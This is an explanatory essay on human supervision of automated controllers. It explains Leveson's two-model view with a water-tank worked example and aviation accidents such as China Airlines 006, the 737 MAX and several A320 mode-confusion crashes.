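# The two models a human supervisor of automation must keep: one of the process, one of its controller

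## Supervising a machine that controls a process

In supervisory control, a person directs a machine that controls something else. A pilot enters a heading and an altitude, and the autopilot moves the control surfaces. An operator in a chemical plant chooses the level for a tank, and a computer opens and closes the valves. The person is the supervisor, who sets the machine's goals, watches it work and can intervene or take over. The machine is the automated controller, which reads sensors and issues commands. The controlled process is the aircraft in flight or the level in the tank.

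In *Engineering a Safer World*, a book on designing systems to prevent accidents, Nancy Leveson (2011) says that a supervisor has to keep two separate models accurate, one of the process and one of the computer controlling it. A supervisor with a wrong model of the process may believe that a tank is half full when it is nearly overflowing. A supervisor who knows how full the tank is can still be wrong about the computer, which may be filling it to a level that somebody entered on the previous shift.

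### The control loop

A thermostat controlling the heater in one room illustrates the idea. The controlled process is the room's temperature, and the goal is the setpoint, say 20 degrees. A sensor measures the air temperature, and its reading is the feedback. When the reading falls below 20, the thermostat takes a control action by commanding the heater to start. The room warms, and at 20 degrees the thermostat switches the heater off. If someone then opens a window, which engineers call a disturbance, the room cools and the cycle begins again.

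A controller uses a process model to get from readings to commands. This is Leveson's term for whatever the controller, human or machine, treats as true about the thing it controls. A simple thermostat's model holds the current temperature, the setpoint and perhaps a few rules about how temperature changes, while the model needed to control air traffic has many variables. Leveson holds that every process model, whether in a computer's logic or in someone's head, must contain the same kinds of information: how the variables ought to relate to one another, their current values, and how the process can move from one state to another.

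Leveson takes four conditions for control from W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. The controller must have a goal. It must be able to affect the state of the process, which in engineering it does through actuators such as valves and motors. It must be able to determine that state through sensors. And it must be or contain a model of the process.

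A controller needs a model as well as a goal, an actuator and a sensor. The need for the model is easier to see once the loop has delays, as every real loop does. Leveson distinguishes three kinds. An actuator may not respond at once to a command ("dead time"), the process may take time to react once the actuator has moved, and the sensor may report only at intervals. A radiator stays hot after the boiler shuts down, so a controller that responds only to the present reading will switch off too late and overheat the room. To switch off in time, it has to estimate where the temperature is heading, and it needs a model to do that.

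An inaccurate model can produce a harmful command even when no component has broken. The software that controlled the descent of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, registered sensor noise as a sign of touchdown and shut off the engines before the craft reached the surface. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* believed that the car deck doors were shut and left the mooring with them open. Leveson attributes both losses to a mismatch between the process and the process model of its controller, whether software or captain. She sorts the resulting bad control into four types: a controller may give an unsafe command, fail to give a necessary one, give a sound one too early or too late, or stop it too soon or apply it too long.

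### The jobs that automation leaves to a person

Someone who heats a room with a wood stove closes the loop by feeling the cold and adding a log. A computer that only processes and displays the measurements can enter this loop without taking over any decisions. The person's role changes more when the computer issues the commands. The person then chooses a setpoint, or a schedule of setpoints, and no longer decides when the heater runs.

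Designers could in principle remove the person altogether. Leveson's reason for keeping one is that people can change their own rules of control while they work, and she illustrates it with an example from a researcher named Thomas, about cruise control in a car. A simple cruise control sets the throttle in proportion to the gap between the desired speed and the actual speed:

throttle = *k* × (desired speed − actual speed)

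The designers choose the rule, including the constant *k*, based on their own model of the car's weight, its engine power and its response time, and of the roads it will use. A driver who meets ice can switch to another rule because the driver's goal or the car's behaviour has changed, but the automated controller keeps its rule until somebody updates it. The human supervisor is therefore needed when the designers' assumptions turn out to be false. Handling these cases is demanding because nobody planned for them.

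Short of direct control, Leveson sees three roles for that person: monitor, backup or partner.

A monitor watches the automated controller for errors. Leveson is pessimistic about this role. People do not stay alert for long when they have nothing to do, as Bainbridge (1983) had argued in *Ironies of Automation* from laboratory studies of vigilance. Even an alert monitor has to know what correct behaviour would look like at each moment, which is hard when the process is meant to change over time, as when a chemical batch passes through a series of temperatures. The monitor may also depend on the computer for all information about the process, and so have no independent way to check the computer.

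A human backup takes over when the automation fails or reaches its limits. Leveson calls this role "equally ineffective" because people who have not been in active control lose their accurate picture of the process and need time to reorient themselves, often when time is short. She says high reliability makes this worse because the backup gets fewer chances to practise.

That leaves partnership, in which person and machine share control. Leveson arrives at it largely by elimination. Until engineers can justify enough confidence in an automated controller to do without monitors, people will have to control the process directly or share the work. She calls the allocation of tasks an unsolved problem, but warns against the common method of automating everything that is easy to automate and giving the person the rest.

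When a human and an automated controller share control, designers must also decide which has final authority. When an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in 1993, its automated system kept the pilots from activating the braking system until it was too late to avoid a bank at the end of the runway. The designers had included this protection to prevent anyone from accidentally deploying the reverse thrusters in flight. The wheels hydroplaned on the wet runway, and for this and other reasons the feedback did not meet the software's criteria for an aircraft on the ground. The pilots knew they had landed, but the design gave priority to the automated controller's process model, which still represented the aircraft as airborne. Leveson lists the protection as one of several factors in the accident.

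### Two models to maintain

Leveson writes that people who supervise automation have two process models to maintain, one of the process and one of the automated controller. This follows almost directly from the model condition, that any controller needs a model of what it controls. A supervisor controls the automated controller by giving it goals, and so needs a model of it. The supervisor also controls the process through the automated controller, and needs a model of the process to choose sensible goals, notice when the automation is failing and take over.

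Suppose someone with a programmable thermostat wakes at six to a cold room. The heater may have broken, or everything may be working and the thermostat is holding the lower temperature set by its night schedule. The room is equally cold either way, so a person who knows about heaters but not about the schedule may well call a repairman.

The passage contains four claims, and they need different kinds of support.

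1. A supervisor has two models to maintain. This is partly a matter of logic, as above, but it implies something that observation can check, namely that people come to grief through errors about the controller while their idea of the process is sound, and the other way round.
2. The design should support both models. Leveson asks, for example, that people be able to learn and understand the rules by which the automation acts, since inconsistent or needlessly complex behaviour can lead to more errors. An experiment can compare designs.
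3. Supervisors should have facilities to experiment with the systems they control and to learn about them, directly or indirectly. Leveson calls this "an appropriate goal", which is a milder thing to say than that safety depends on it.
4. Supervisors should keep some manual involvement, to update their models, maintain their skills and preserve their self-confidence. The reason Leveson gives is flat and general: "Simply observing will degrade human supervisory skills and confidence."

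The book cites no source for any of these sentences. The last is the most open to challenge because it predicts that two quite different things, skill and confidence, will both decline regardless of the type of task or the amount of watching.

In a diagram in Leveson's chapter on hazard analysis (the search for ways a system could cause harm, before it does), the supervisor has an extra process model. Dotted lines connect the supervisor directly to the sensors and actuators of the process, bypassing the automated controller. A supervisor who serves as a backup may need direct access to the actuators in order to act once the controller has failed. Monitoring requires direct input from the sensors, so that the supervisor can detect when the automation is "confused" (Leveson's word) and is passing on false information about the process.

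In the heated room, the two direct lines would be an ordinary thermometer on the far wall and a switch on the heater. If the thermostat's sensor sits in a warm corner behind the television, its display will read 20 degrees while the rest of the room is cold, and the supervisor can discover the fault only by checking the other thermometer. The supervisor is also a controller, so Ashby's conditions, including observation and action, apply at this level too. Without the direct lines, the supervisor could observe and act on the process only through the machine under supervision.

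The supervisor's line to the actuators gives one piece of equipment two controllers, and Leveson asks analysts to examine every such arrangement for coordination failures. The two controllers can issue conflicting commands, or each can leave a task to the other so that neither does it. A supervisor who commands the actuators directly therefore still needs to know what the automation is doing.

Leveson rejects the common belief that automation will let a company employ people with less training. She says that the skill and knowledge required "almost always go up", because the supervisor still needs to understand the process and must now understand its automated controller too. Automation also adds tasks. In a cockpit, it can create a lot of data entry during the approach to an airport, when the pilots are already busy and should be looking out for other aircraft.

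"Almost always" may be too strong, though. Most people who own a thermostat know less about heating than their great-grandparents knew about stoves, but they come to no harm because they can put on a sweater and call someone if the heating fails. Leveson's remark is most convincing where the supervisor must personally catch and handle the failure, as on a flight deck or in the control room of a plant that nobody can safely shut down at short notice.

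### Where the idea came from

Supervisory control was in use before there was a theory of it. The US National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) reported that it had been emerging in the process industries for several decades. It began with electromechanical controllers that an operator could adjust to hold a variable within limits; the report gives the home thermostat as an example. By 1983 a typical plant had a central control room where operators could see many measured signals and work the valves and pumps.

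During the 1970s and early 1980s, psychologists and engineers began to study what this work required of people. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, drew much of that research together in a paper first presented at a conference in Baden-Baden in 1982. Her central irony was that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human contribution may be. Designers who regard operators as unreliable try to eliminate them, but then leave them the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The paper appeared again in 1987 as a book chapter, which *The ironies of human factors* (2025) describes as highly cited.

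Both models are recognisable in Bainbridge's paper, though she did not speak of two models. The model of the process is the picture that operators build up over time when they control a plant by hand. She wrote that they carry in their heads the results of their own predictions and decisions about the plant's present state. Knowledge of the controller matters in her argument that if people must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to reach them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even where another method would be technically more efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with the computer cannot trace how far the disagreement goes.

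Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher whose work Leveson calls pioneering, proposed replacing the term "human error" with "human–task mismatch". He regarded many operators' errors as failed experiments in an unforgiving environment. If he was right, a mistake is evidence about the task and the equipment as well as the person.

Leveson, a computer scientist, came to the subject after an engineer at Hughes Aircraft telephoned her about "software safety" in a torpedo. She adopted Bainbridge's ironies and Rasmussen's view of error and restated them in the vocabulary of control theory, where a person and a program are both controllers and both can hold a false process model. An analyst can then go through a design and ask how each model might become inaccurate, as Leveson's method of hazard analysis requires. In the opening chapter of *An STPA Primer* (2013), a tutorial on that method, she argued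 that as operators become supervisors, engineers can no longer treat operators' mistakes as random failures, like the failure of a relay, because the design of the system produces many of them. Engineers have been slow to change their tools. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) says that most of these tools are 50 to 70 years old, and lists the role of humans among the things that have changed since.

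## What each model contains, and why one cannot replace the other

To check both models, an analyst needs a list of what belongs in each. The example of a water tank is enough to make that list. The tank has a floor area of 1 square metre, and a plant draws 4 litres a minute from it. An automated controller adjusts the inflow, up to 8 litres a minute, to keep the water 1.00 metre deep. An alarm sounds if the level falls to 0.90 metres.

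### The contents of the two models

The model of the process begins with the current state: how deep the water is and how fast it is flowing in and out. It also needs the dynamics, meaning how the state changes. One line covers them here, because 1 litre a minute is 60 litres an hour, and 60 litres spread over 1 square metre make a layer 0.06 metres deep:

rise in level (metres per hour) = 0.06 × (inflow − outflow), with flows in litres per minute

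The supervisor must also know the limits, such as the 8 litres a minute and the height of the tank's rim, and the possible disturbances, such as a jump in demand or a leak.

Displays show most of the current state, and the supervisor has to supply the rest. Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, use formal logic to describe what operators know. They call the displayed part "explicit" knowledge and the remembered part "mental model" knowledge, and treat what an operator knows at any moment as the result of combining the two. A driver who sees 40 mph on the speedometer and remembers just passing a 25 mph speed limit sign can work out that a speeding ticket is possible. Some important quantities have no sensor. Montes (2016), in *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, a thesis that extends Leveson's method of hazard analysis, gives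 the example of an aircraft's total energy, which a person or computer has to calculate from altitude and airspeed.

A supervisor could know all this about the tank and still have no idea what the controller will do next. That takes a different set of facts:

- The controller's goals. The setpoint may be 1.00 metre, or someone may have changed it.
- Its active mode. A mode is one of several mutually exclusive sets of behaviour. In automatic mode this controller varies the inflow to hold the level, and in manual mode it delivers whatever flow the supervisor sets.
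- Its rules, which turn readings into commands and alarms.
- The limits of its authority. Montes points out that some controllers ignore a request that might be hazardous, as when a flight computer limits the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) that a pilot can demand. The supervisor needs to know which requests the controller will refuse and whether anyone can override the refusal.
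- Its behaviour when something fails. If the level sensor goes dead, the controller might freeze the inflow, shut it off or hand the job back. A driver, in Montes's example, should know that the cruise control will disengage on a steep hill.
- Its own process model, including which sensor supplies it.

Because of the last item, the supervisor's model of the controller has to include the controller's own model of the process. The pilots at Warsaw could make sense of the unresponsive brakes only if they knew that the computer still registered the aircraft as airborne. The tank's controller, too, relies only on a sensor reading. If the reading is wrong, the controller will act wrongly, but a supervisor who knows the reading and where it comes from can predict how.

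Pilots puzzled by automation arrived at much the same list. Barshi, Degani and colleagues recall in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that when automated flight control was new in airliners, Earl Wiener observed crews in the cockpit and found that they wanted to know four things: what the automation was doing, why it was doing it, how they had got into their present situation and what it would do next. Answering the last question takes both models, since what the controller does next depends on how the process changes the controller's readings.

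### How a controller hides a leak

Suppose the tank starts to leak, and the leak grows by half a litre per minute every hour. Each time the reading falls slightly, the controller raises the inflow.

| Hour | Leak (L/min) | Inflow (L/min) | Level (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 1.00 |
| 10.6 | 5.3 | 8 | 0.90 |

For eight hours the level hardly moves. Then the inflow reaches its limit while the leak keeps growing, and the level starts to drop, slowly at first. After *t* more hours it has fallen by 0.015 × *t*² metres, or 0.10 metres when *t* is about 2.6. By the time the alarm sounds, more water is going to the leak than to the plant.

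Engineers call this masking. The controller compensates for a fault in the process and so hides it from a supervisor who watches only the controlled variable, which here is the level. Leveson mentions masking as one of the drawbacks of monitoring through a computer, since the person gets less direct information and failures may be silent. The controller in this example has no defect, and the better it holds the level, the longer the leak stays hidden.

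Masking does more damage if the supervisor takes over. Suppose the supervisor switches to manual at hour 8 and sets the inflow to 4 litres a minute, which has always kept this tank's level steady. The tank now loses 8 litres a minute and receives 4, so the level falls by 0.24 metres an hour and the alarm sounds in less than 25 minutes. The supervisor might reasonably suspect that switching to manual had broken something.

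A display of the inflow next to the level would have revealed the leak much earlier, or at least shown that something was wrong. At hour 2 the supervisor would read a level of 1.00 metre and an inflow of 5 litres a minute. A leak of 1 litre a minute would produce those readings, but so would a level sensor whose reading drifts down by 0.06 metres an hour relative to the true level. With the faulty sensor, the controller would add an extra litre a minute to keep the reading at 1.00, and the real level would rise by 0.06 metres an hour. A flow meter on the pipe to the plant would not distinguish the two faults, because it would show 4 litres a minute either way.

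Looking back through the records doesn't help either. If the drift began at zero and sped up in step with the leak, by 0.03 metres an hour every hour, the two histories would match at every moment. But the two faults need opposite responses, because the leaking tank needs the extra water, while the tank with the bad sensor is on its way to overflowing.

Under Moses and Shamo's definition, which fits this case, a person can tell two states of the world apart exactly when the information available to them differs between the two. Their example is the warning light for low brake fluid in a car. While the light is off, the driver knows that the fluid is above the critical level but not whether it is leaking. If the light may be faulty, the driver knows neither.

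For the tank, the missing information has to come from something other than the controller's own sensor. A glass tube on the side of the tank would do the job that the thermometer on the far wall did in the heated room. At hour 2 it would show 1.00 metre if the tank were leaking and 1.06 metres if the sensor were drifting as described. (The supervisor could also separate the two explanations with a deliberate test, which is a subject of its own.)

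### Right and wrong in four combinations

Since either model can be right or wrong, there are four possible situations, and the tank at hour 8 can illustrate them all.

A supervisor with two sound models knows that the tank is leaking 4 litres a minute. They also know that the controller has been making up the loss and has just run out of capacity. The supervisor leaves the automation on, cuts the demand and sends someone to find the leak.

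Another supervisor has seen the puddle and knows how fast the leak is growing, but expects the controller to raise an alarm when the inflow reaches its maximum. The alarm depends only on the level. This supervisor has the right model of the process but spends 2.6 hours waiting for a warning that the controller was not built to give at that point.

A supervisor can also understand the controller perfectly and be mistaken about the tank. They may know the setpoint, the rule and the current inflow, but assume without checking the meter that the plant is drawing 8 litres a minute. The controller's behaviour then makes complete sense to them, so they don't look for a leak.

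The supervisor who is wrong about both the process and its controller may be the most comfortable of the four. This person believes the tank is sound and the controller feeds it a steady 4 litres a minute. The two errors fit together, because a sound tank with that inflow would stay at 1.00 metre, which is what the display shows. Watching the level more carefully would only strengthen both beliefs. Looking at the inflow would show that both are wrong, because anyone who knows the controller's rule can use its command as evidence about the process.

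### China Airlines Flight 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP flying from Taipei to Los Angeles with 274 people on board lost thrust on its No. 4 engine, the outermost on the right wing. With more thrust on the left, an aircraft tends to turn and roll to the right. An autopilot holding the wings level counteracts this, much as the tank's controller adds water to offset the leak. The flight can look normal while the correction grows, and a pilot who then disconnects the autopilot has to deal with the whole imbalance at once.

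The captain lost control and the aircraft plunged before the crew recovered it. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 747SP-09 N4522V, Tuesday 19 February 1985* gives the recorded forces as 4.8 times gravity descending through 30,552 feet and 5.1 times at 19,083 feet. The aircraft suffered major structural damage, but only two people were seriously injured.

The NTSB, the American accident investigator, determined that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the malfunction and his failure to monitor the flight instruments properly. It named his over-reliance on the autopilot after the loss of thrust as a contributing factor. It also concluded that the autopilot had effectively masked the approaching loss of control while he was occupied with the engine and then with the falling airspeed.

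The captain knew that an engine had lost thrust, so his model of the process was right on the most obvious point, but he apparently didn't know how much the autopilot was doing to keep the aircraft straight. University of Bielefeld's *A 1985 B747 Incident*, a commentary published with a transcription of the official report, puts more emphasis on the altitude. According to the commentary, the aircraft was too high to stay level above its stalling speed after losing an engine, so the crew had to lower the nose immediately, and the autopilot was not designed for those conditions. By that account, the captain missed both a limit of the process and a limit of the controller.

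The parallel with the tank is imperfect. The tank's level display gave no sign of trouble for eight hours, but the NTSB's finding about the instruments implies that they would have alerted the captain if he had been watching them. The autopilot masked the problem while his attention was elsewhere. Investigators also cannot recover exactly what he believed at the time, so sorting his errors into two models is an interpretation made afterwards.

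### The Boeing 737 MAX

The crew of Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, had no model of one of their automated controllers, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), because they did not know it existed. Boeing added MCAS to the 737 MAX, a new version of an older airliner, to make it feel and pitch like its predecessor. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable tail surface that sets the aircraft's nose-up or nose-down trim. Barshi and colleagues reconstruct the flight from the findings of the Indonesian and American investigators.

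Pilots of the 737 MAX can move the stabiliser with a hand wheel or with thumb switches that run an electric motor. Three automated functions can run the same motor: the autopilot, a speed trim system and MCAS. To protect against a runaway motor, a switch under the cockpit floor cuts the motor off when a pilot moves the control column against the direction of the trim. A pilot can therefore pull back to stop the autopilot from wrongly trimming the nose down, but this does not stop MCAS. Its designers meant MCAS to push the column forward while a pilot was pulling back, so the aircraft disables the floor switch when MCAS is active.

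In situations that look the same to the pilot, the same pull on the column sometimes stops the trim and sometimes does nothing. Barshi and colleagues call this apparent non-determinism. An engineer with the diagram can predict the result every time, but a pilot can predict it only by knowing which of the three functions is moving the stabiliser. They class the problem as a kind of mode error, and argue that designers could have found it on paper by comparing a formal model of the machine with a model of what the pilot knows.

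On Flight 610, MCAS used data from the left angle-of-attack sensor, which was giving false readings. When the crew retracted the flaps after takeoff, they unknowingly armed MCAS, and it began to trim the nose down. The captain trimmed the nose back up with his thumb switch through 21 activations, then asked the first officer to take the controls. The first officer did not trim back far enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

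While the captain was flying, he kept the aircraft in trim by feel, without knowing what he was working against. He never told the first officer about the trimming, and Barshi and colleagues suggest that he may not have been fully conscious of it. He also could not have explained the controller, MCAS, because nobody had told him about it. MCAS worked only with the flaps up, and knowing that might have saved the flight. The captain ordered the flaps out again at one point, and according to the paper the aircraft could have landed safely if they had stayed out. But somebody raised them again, and the published transcript of the cockpit recording contains no discussion of it.

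Missing knowledge of MCAS explains only part of what happened. The confusion on Flight 610 began at takeoff, before MCAS activated, when false sensor readings set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column continuously. Alerts then showed that the left and right instruments disagreed, and the crew had to decide which side to trust while the column shook. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, although its crew supposedly knew about MCAS and had recently reviewed the procedure for disabling it. Evidently a supervisor can know that a controller exists, and how to switch it off, and still be unable to use that knowledge in the time available.

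### An experiment with the command signal

Accident reports cannot show how much difference one missing piece of information made, because distraction, fear and training also varied. Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024) isolated one such piece, the command, in *Embodied Supervision*. People who steer by hand know what they are commanding because they can feel their hand move. A supervisor usually sees only the result of the automation's command, not the command itself.

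Ten people aged 20 to 26 took part as supervisors. A human operator played the part of the automation, moving a joystick whose position set the speed of a cursor and trying to keep the cursor on one moving target. The supervisor's screen showed the cursor and three targets, all moving apparently at random. Occasionally, when two targets passed close to each other, the operator's task switched from one to the other. The supervisor pressed a key to show which target the operator was following, and was scored on the share of each 90-second trial in which the answer was right.

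Each participant did this under three conditions. In one, they had only the screen. In another, a bar linked a second joystick to the operator's, and participants could see it move. In the third, they rested a hand on the linked joystick and let it move their hand back and forth.

There is a mathematical reason to expect the command to help. If the operator pushes the joystick in proportion to the gap between cursor and target, an observer can run the rule backwards:

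estimated target position = cursor position + command / *K*

Here *K* is the strength of the operator's response to a given gap. In a simulation with a standard model of a human operator, this estimate had an average error of 0.46, against 0.66 for an observer who assumed that the cursor was on the target. Because the formula contains *K*, which is part of the controller's rule, a supervisor needs at least a rough model of the controller to learn anything from its commands.

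The effect on people was small. They were right 86.6 per cent of the time with no command signal, 84.7 per cent when they could see the joystick and 88.3 per cent when they could feel it. Only the difference between seeing and feeling was statistically significant, so the experiment did not show that the command signal improves accuracy. Participants answered faster with the signal (in 0.49 seconds when they felt it and 0.56 when they saw it, against 0.61 without it), but the paper reports significance only for accuracy.

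The operator tracked the target less accurately when the bar linked the joysticks, partly because there was more mass to move. The supervisors' scores depended heavily on the operator's performance, so the link would have lowered scores in both conditions that supplied the command. Participants had practised the supervisor's task with the screen alone and with a hand on the joystick, but never by watching the joystick, which may be one reason why seeing it did not help. Some said they ignored it or found it distracting.

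The task was also narrower than supervising a tank or an aircraft. Participants had to infer the controller's goal, and nothing in the process went wrong, so the study does not test whether a command signal exposes a masked fault. The argument from the tank is still the better support for that claim. Gilbert and colleagues add a caution for designers that the same signal can help or distract depending on how it reaches the person.

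### One model, two or three

Most of the time nobody deals with the tank and its controller separately, so why should a supervisor think of them separately? In a single model of the combined system, the water goes to whatever level one sets. This is simpler than either of the two models, and in the example it stays true for eight hours. Moses and Shamo themselves use something like it. The three agents in their formalism are the human, the environment and an "automaton", which is the entire system that the person operates. When they describe a driver, the automaton is the car, and they don't separate the engine from whatever controls it.

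The combined model works until the mode changes or the person takes over. In manual mode, the supervisor sets a flow instead of a level, so the tank no longer settles at a chosen level. The level now depends on the leak, which the combined model leaves out because it made no difference to the level for eight hours. The captain of Flight 006 faced a similar change, because the aircraft's straight flight under the autopilot was a poor guide to how it would fly without it.

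Somebody who prefers a single model can repair it by adding the inflow, its limit, the controller's modes and the behaviour of the tank when the controller is off. This would work, but the result would contain a model of the tank alone and a model of the controller, so it would be two models under one name. How a person stores them matters less than whether the person can imagine the process without the controller and still predict what it will do. The combined model is enough where nobody will ever have to take over and the controller has only one mode, as with a simple thermostat in a flat.

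Other writers think two models are too few. Montes reproduces an early diagram of Leveson's in which the human controller has a third model, of the context in which the system operates. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) applies Leveson's method to the distress that a self-driving car can cause its occupants. It likewise lists a human controller's beliefs about the environment, the automated controller and the controlled process.

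A third model would add nothing for the tank. If the supervisor learns that the plant will draw 6 litres a minute tomorrow, that draw is a disturbance and belongs in the model of the process. With the same growing leak, the inflow would then reach its limit after four hours instead of eight.

In a self-driving car, the same facts can bear on both the process and its controller. In a scenario from Sirgabsou and colleagues, the car turns into a narrow street in poor light, and a pedestrian pulled along by a dog steps out from between parked cars. The pedestrian and the dog stop short. The car could slow down and steer around them, but it makes an emergency stop, and the occupant worries that another vehicle will hit it from behind. To judge that manoeuvre, the occupant needs to know what the pedestrian was doing and what was following the car. These facts bear on the process because they determine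 whether stopping is dangerous. They also bear on the controller, because what the car detects may differ from what the occupant sees, and because a car of this kind can drive itself only under specified road and weather conditions.

When the surroundings affect only the process, they fit under disturbances. When they also determine how the controller will behave, a separate entry for the environment makes them harder for an analyst to forget. The reason for adding it is convenience, and Sirgabsou and colleagues, who apply their framework to one illustrative scenario, do not test whether analysts find more hazards with three models than with two. Once analysts start adding entries, it is also hard to say where they should stop. Montes would have them ask which other controllers share the job and what motives each one has, including private ones, such as a pilot's wish to get home early.

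## How supervisors misjudge what the automation will do

*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a paper on aviation, military systems and medicine, gives three main reasons why supervisors have trouble with modes. They misidentify the active mode, they do not understand how it behaves, or they have difficulty with prediction.

In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) defines an automation surprise as system behaviour that differs from what the operator's mental model predicts. A common source of these surprises is mode confusion, in which the supervisor believes one mode is active when another is.

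The confusion can last a long time before it surprises the supervisor. Suppose the supervisor of the water tank believes the controller is in automatic mode, but somebody has left it in manual at 4 litres a minute. The tank has no leak and the plant draws 4 litres a minute, so the level stays at 1.00 metre in either mode. Then the plant's draw rises to 6 litres a minute. In automatic, the controller would raise the inflow to match, but in manual the inflow stays at 4, so the level falls by 0.12 metres an hour and the alarm sounds after 50 minutes. The supervisor may have been wrong for the whole shift, but the level display could not have revealed it until the draw changed.

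### Kinds of mode and what changes them

Designers add modes to give people more ways to do a job. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) counted at least five ways to change altitude with an airliner's flight management system, the computer that can fly a programmed route from takeoff to landing.

Leveson sorts modes into four kinds. A controller operating mode is a set of related behaviours of the controller, such as normal operation, shutdown or fault handling. A supervisory mode determines who or what directs the controller. An aircraft's flight guidance system, for instance, may take commands from the pilots or from another computer that the pilots supervise. A display mode determines what a screen shows and how the user should read it. The controlled process can also have operating modes. In Leveson's example, whether a mobile robot that services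 heat-resistant tiles can safely extend its stabiliser legs may depend on whether it is travelling or working.

She also lists four ways to trigger a mode change. To illustrate them, suppose the tank's controller has a third mode, fast fill, which runs the inflow at its maximum.

1. The supervisor selects a new mode directly, for example by switching from automatic to manual.
2. The supervisor enters data or a command, and this changes the mode. A higher setpoint might start a fast fill every time, or only if the controller is in automatic, or only if the water is far below the new setpoint.
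3. The supervisor does nothing, and the controller changes mode because the process has changed. Fast fill ends, for example, when the water reaches the setpoint.
4. The supervisor selects one mode and gets another. A request for manual control when the tank is almost empty might start a fast fill, because the designers wanted to keep the pump from running dry.

Leveson calls a mode change indirect when the automation makes it without an explicit instruction from the operator. For example, an operator may type in a setpoint and get a fast fill without having asked for a new mode. To predict the change, the operator needs to know the automation's rule for changing modes and often the depth of the water.

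### How the logic misleads

Suppose fast fill starts only when the water is more than 0.20 metres below the new setpoint. A supervisor raises the setpoint to 1.20 metres on Monday, when the water is at 1.05, and gets an ordinary adjustment. On Tuesday, with the water at 0.95, the same entry starts a fast fill. Nothing random has happened. The controller is deterministic, which means that its next mode follows from a fixed rule:

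next mode = *f*(current mode, state of the process, supervisor's action)

Leveson recommends determinism as a safety feature, but says that consistency requires more. Automation is inconsistent from the operator's point of view if the same input produces different behaviour for a reason other than something the operator did. Supervisors know one input to *f*, their own action, but perhaps only part of the others, the mode and the process state. When two situations look the same to them but *f* gives different results, they cannot predict the outcome, however carefully they watch. Pilots of the 737 MAX had this problem when the same pull on the control column sometimes stopped the trim and sometimes did not.

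Leveson's example of inconsistency is a protection function on the Airbus A320. It worked in every configuration of the automation except altitude acquisition, the mode that levels the aircraft off as it nears a selected altitude. She links that exception to an accident. A pilot who has seen the protection work in every other mode has good reason to expect it in this one, so more experience could make that mistake more likely.

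Wrong expectations also affect where people look. Pilots of conventional aircraft learn to scan a fixed set of instruments repeatedly. Some A320 pilots report that they instead decide where to look based on what they expect the automation to do. They may ignore a reading for a long time if they do not expect it to change. This saves effort while their model of the controller is right, but when the model is wrong, they are unlikely to be looking at the reading that would show them the error.

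A command can also have unintended side effects, doing what the supervisor wanted and something else besides. An approach to an airport is busy, so pilots often program it as soon as air traffic control assigns a runway. On the A320, if they later enter a different runway, the automation deletes all the altitude and speed constraints they had entered, even though these may still apply. Leveson takes the example from an A320 simulator study by Sarter and Woods, in which experienced pilots did not know about the deletion and would not have discovered it by checking that the new runway had been entered.

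In an interface error, the machine interprets a person's input differently than intended, or the person misinterprets the machine's output. Many people have made the input error in a word processor, typing a sentence to insert it and overwriting the next one instead. Leveson's example of the output error is an operating-room device that Cook and colleagues studied. It had a warm-up mode and a normal mode, and returned to warm-up whenever the operator adjusted either of two settings. It did not show which mode it was in or when the mode changed. Four alarm conditions shared two messages, and the meaning of each message depended on the mode, so the operator had to work out the mode during surgery to find out what was wrong.

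### The entry "33"

On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg crashed into Mont Sainte-Odile. Leveson uses the accident to illustrate an input error, quoting an account by Sarter and Woods.

The crew had set the automation to follow a track over the ground and a flight path angle (the slope of the descent). Air traffic control then gave them headings to fly. To enter a heading, they may have pushed a button that switches the horizontal mode from track to heading and the vertical mode from flight path angle to vertical speed. When the pilots entered "33" for a slope of 3.3 degrees, the automation applied it as a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The pilots did not notice this in time.

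The size of the error follows from the geometry of a descent:

rate of descent = ground speed × tan(flight path angle)

At an assumed ground speed of 140 knots, typical for an approach, the aircraft covers about 14,200 feet a minute. On a 3.3-degree slope, it would lose about 820 feet a minute. A descent of 3,300 feet a minute is four times as fast and corresponds to a slope of about 13 degrees.

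Sarter and Woods point out that the display showed the two targets almost identically, although pilots would say "two thousand five hundred feet" for one and "two-point-five degrees" for the other. A pilot had to check a separate mode indication to know which target the number represented.

By this account, the interface error began when the button, as a side effect, changed a vertical setting that the crew had no reason to touch. The button press is also the least certain step. Leveson says only that the sequence "is believed to be a cause", and the account she quotes says that the crew "may have" switched modes. The same entry would have had the same result if the aircraft had been in vertical speed mode all along and the pilots had been mistaken about the mode. Separating the button's two functions would prevent only the first version of events, while making the two numbers look different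 would help in both.

### Bangalore, 1990

Two years earlier, another A320 had crashed short of the runway at Bangalore, India. Sarter and Woods say that the pilot had unknowingly put the aircraft into a mode called open descent. In this mode, the throttles go to idle and the automation controls speed only by raising or lowering the nose, so the aircraft has to descend to keep its speed. The automation also ignores any altitude constraints that the pilots have programmed.

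Pilots could get into open descent in three ways. They could select a lower altitude and pull the altitude knob, pull the speed knob while the aircraft was in "expedite" mode, or just select a lower altitude while the automation was in altitude acquisition.

According to the accounts of the crash, the automation switched to altitude acquisition by itself when the aircraft came within 200 feet of an altitude the pilot had entered earlier. The pilot then selected a lower altitude. Outside that 200-foot band, this would only have changed the target, but inside it the selection also started open descent. The pilot was not expecting a mode change, so he may not have been watching the mode indications closely. The crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

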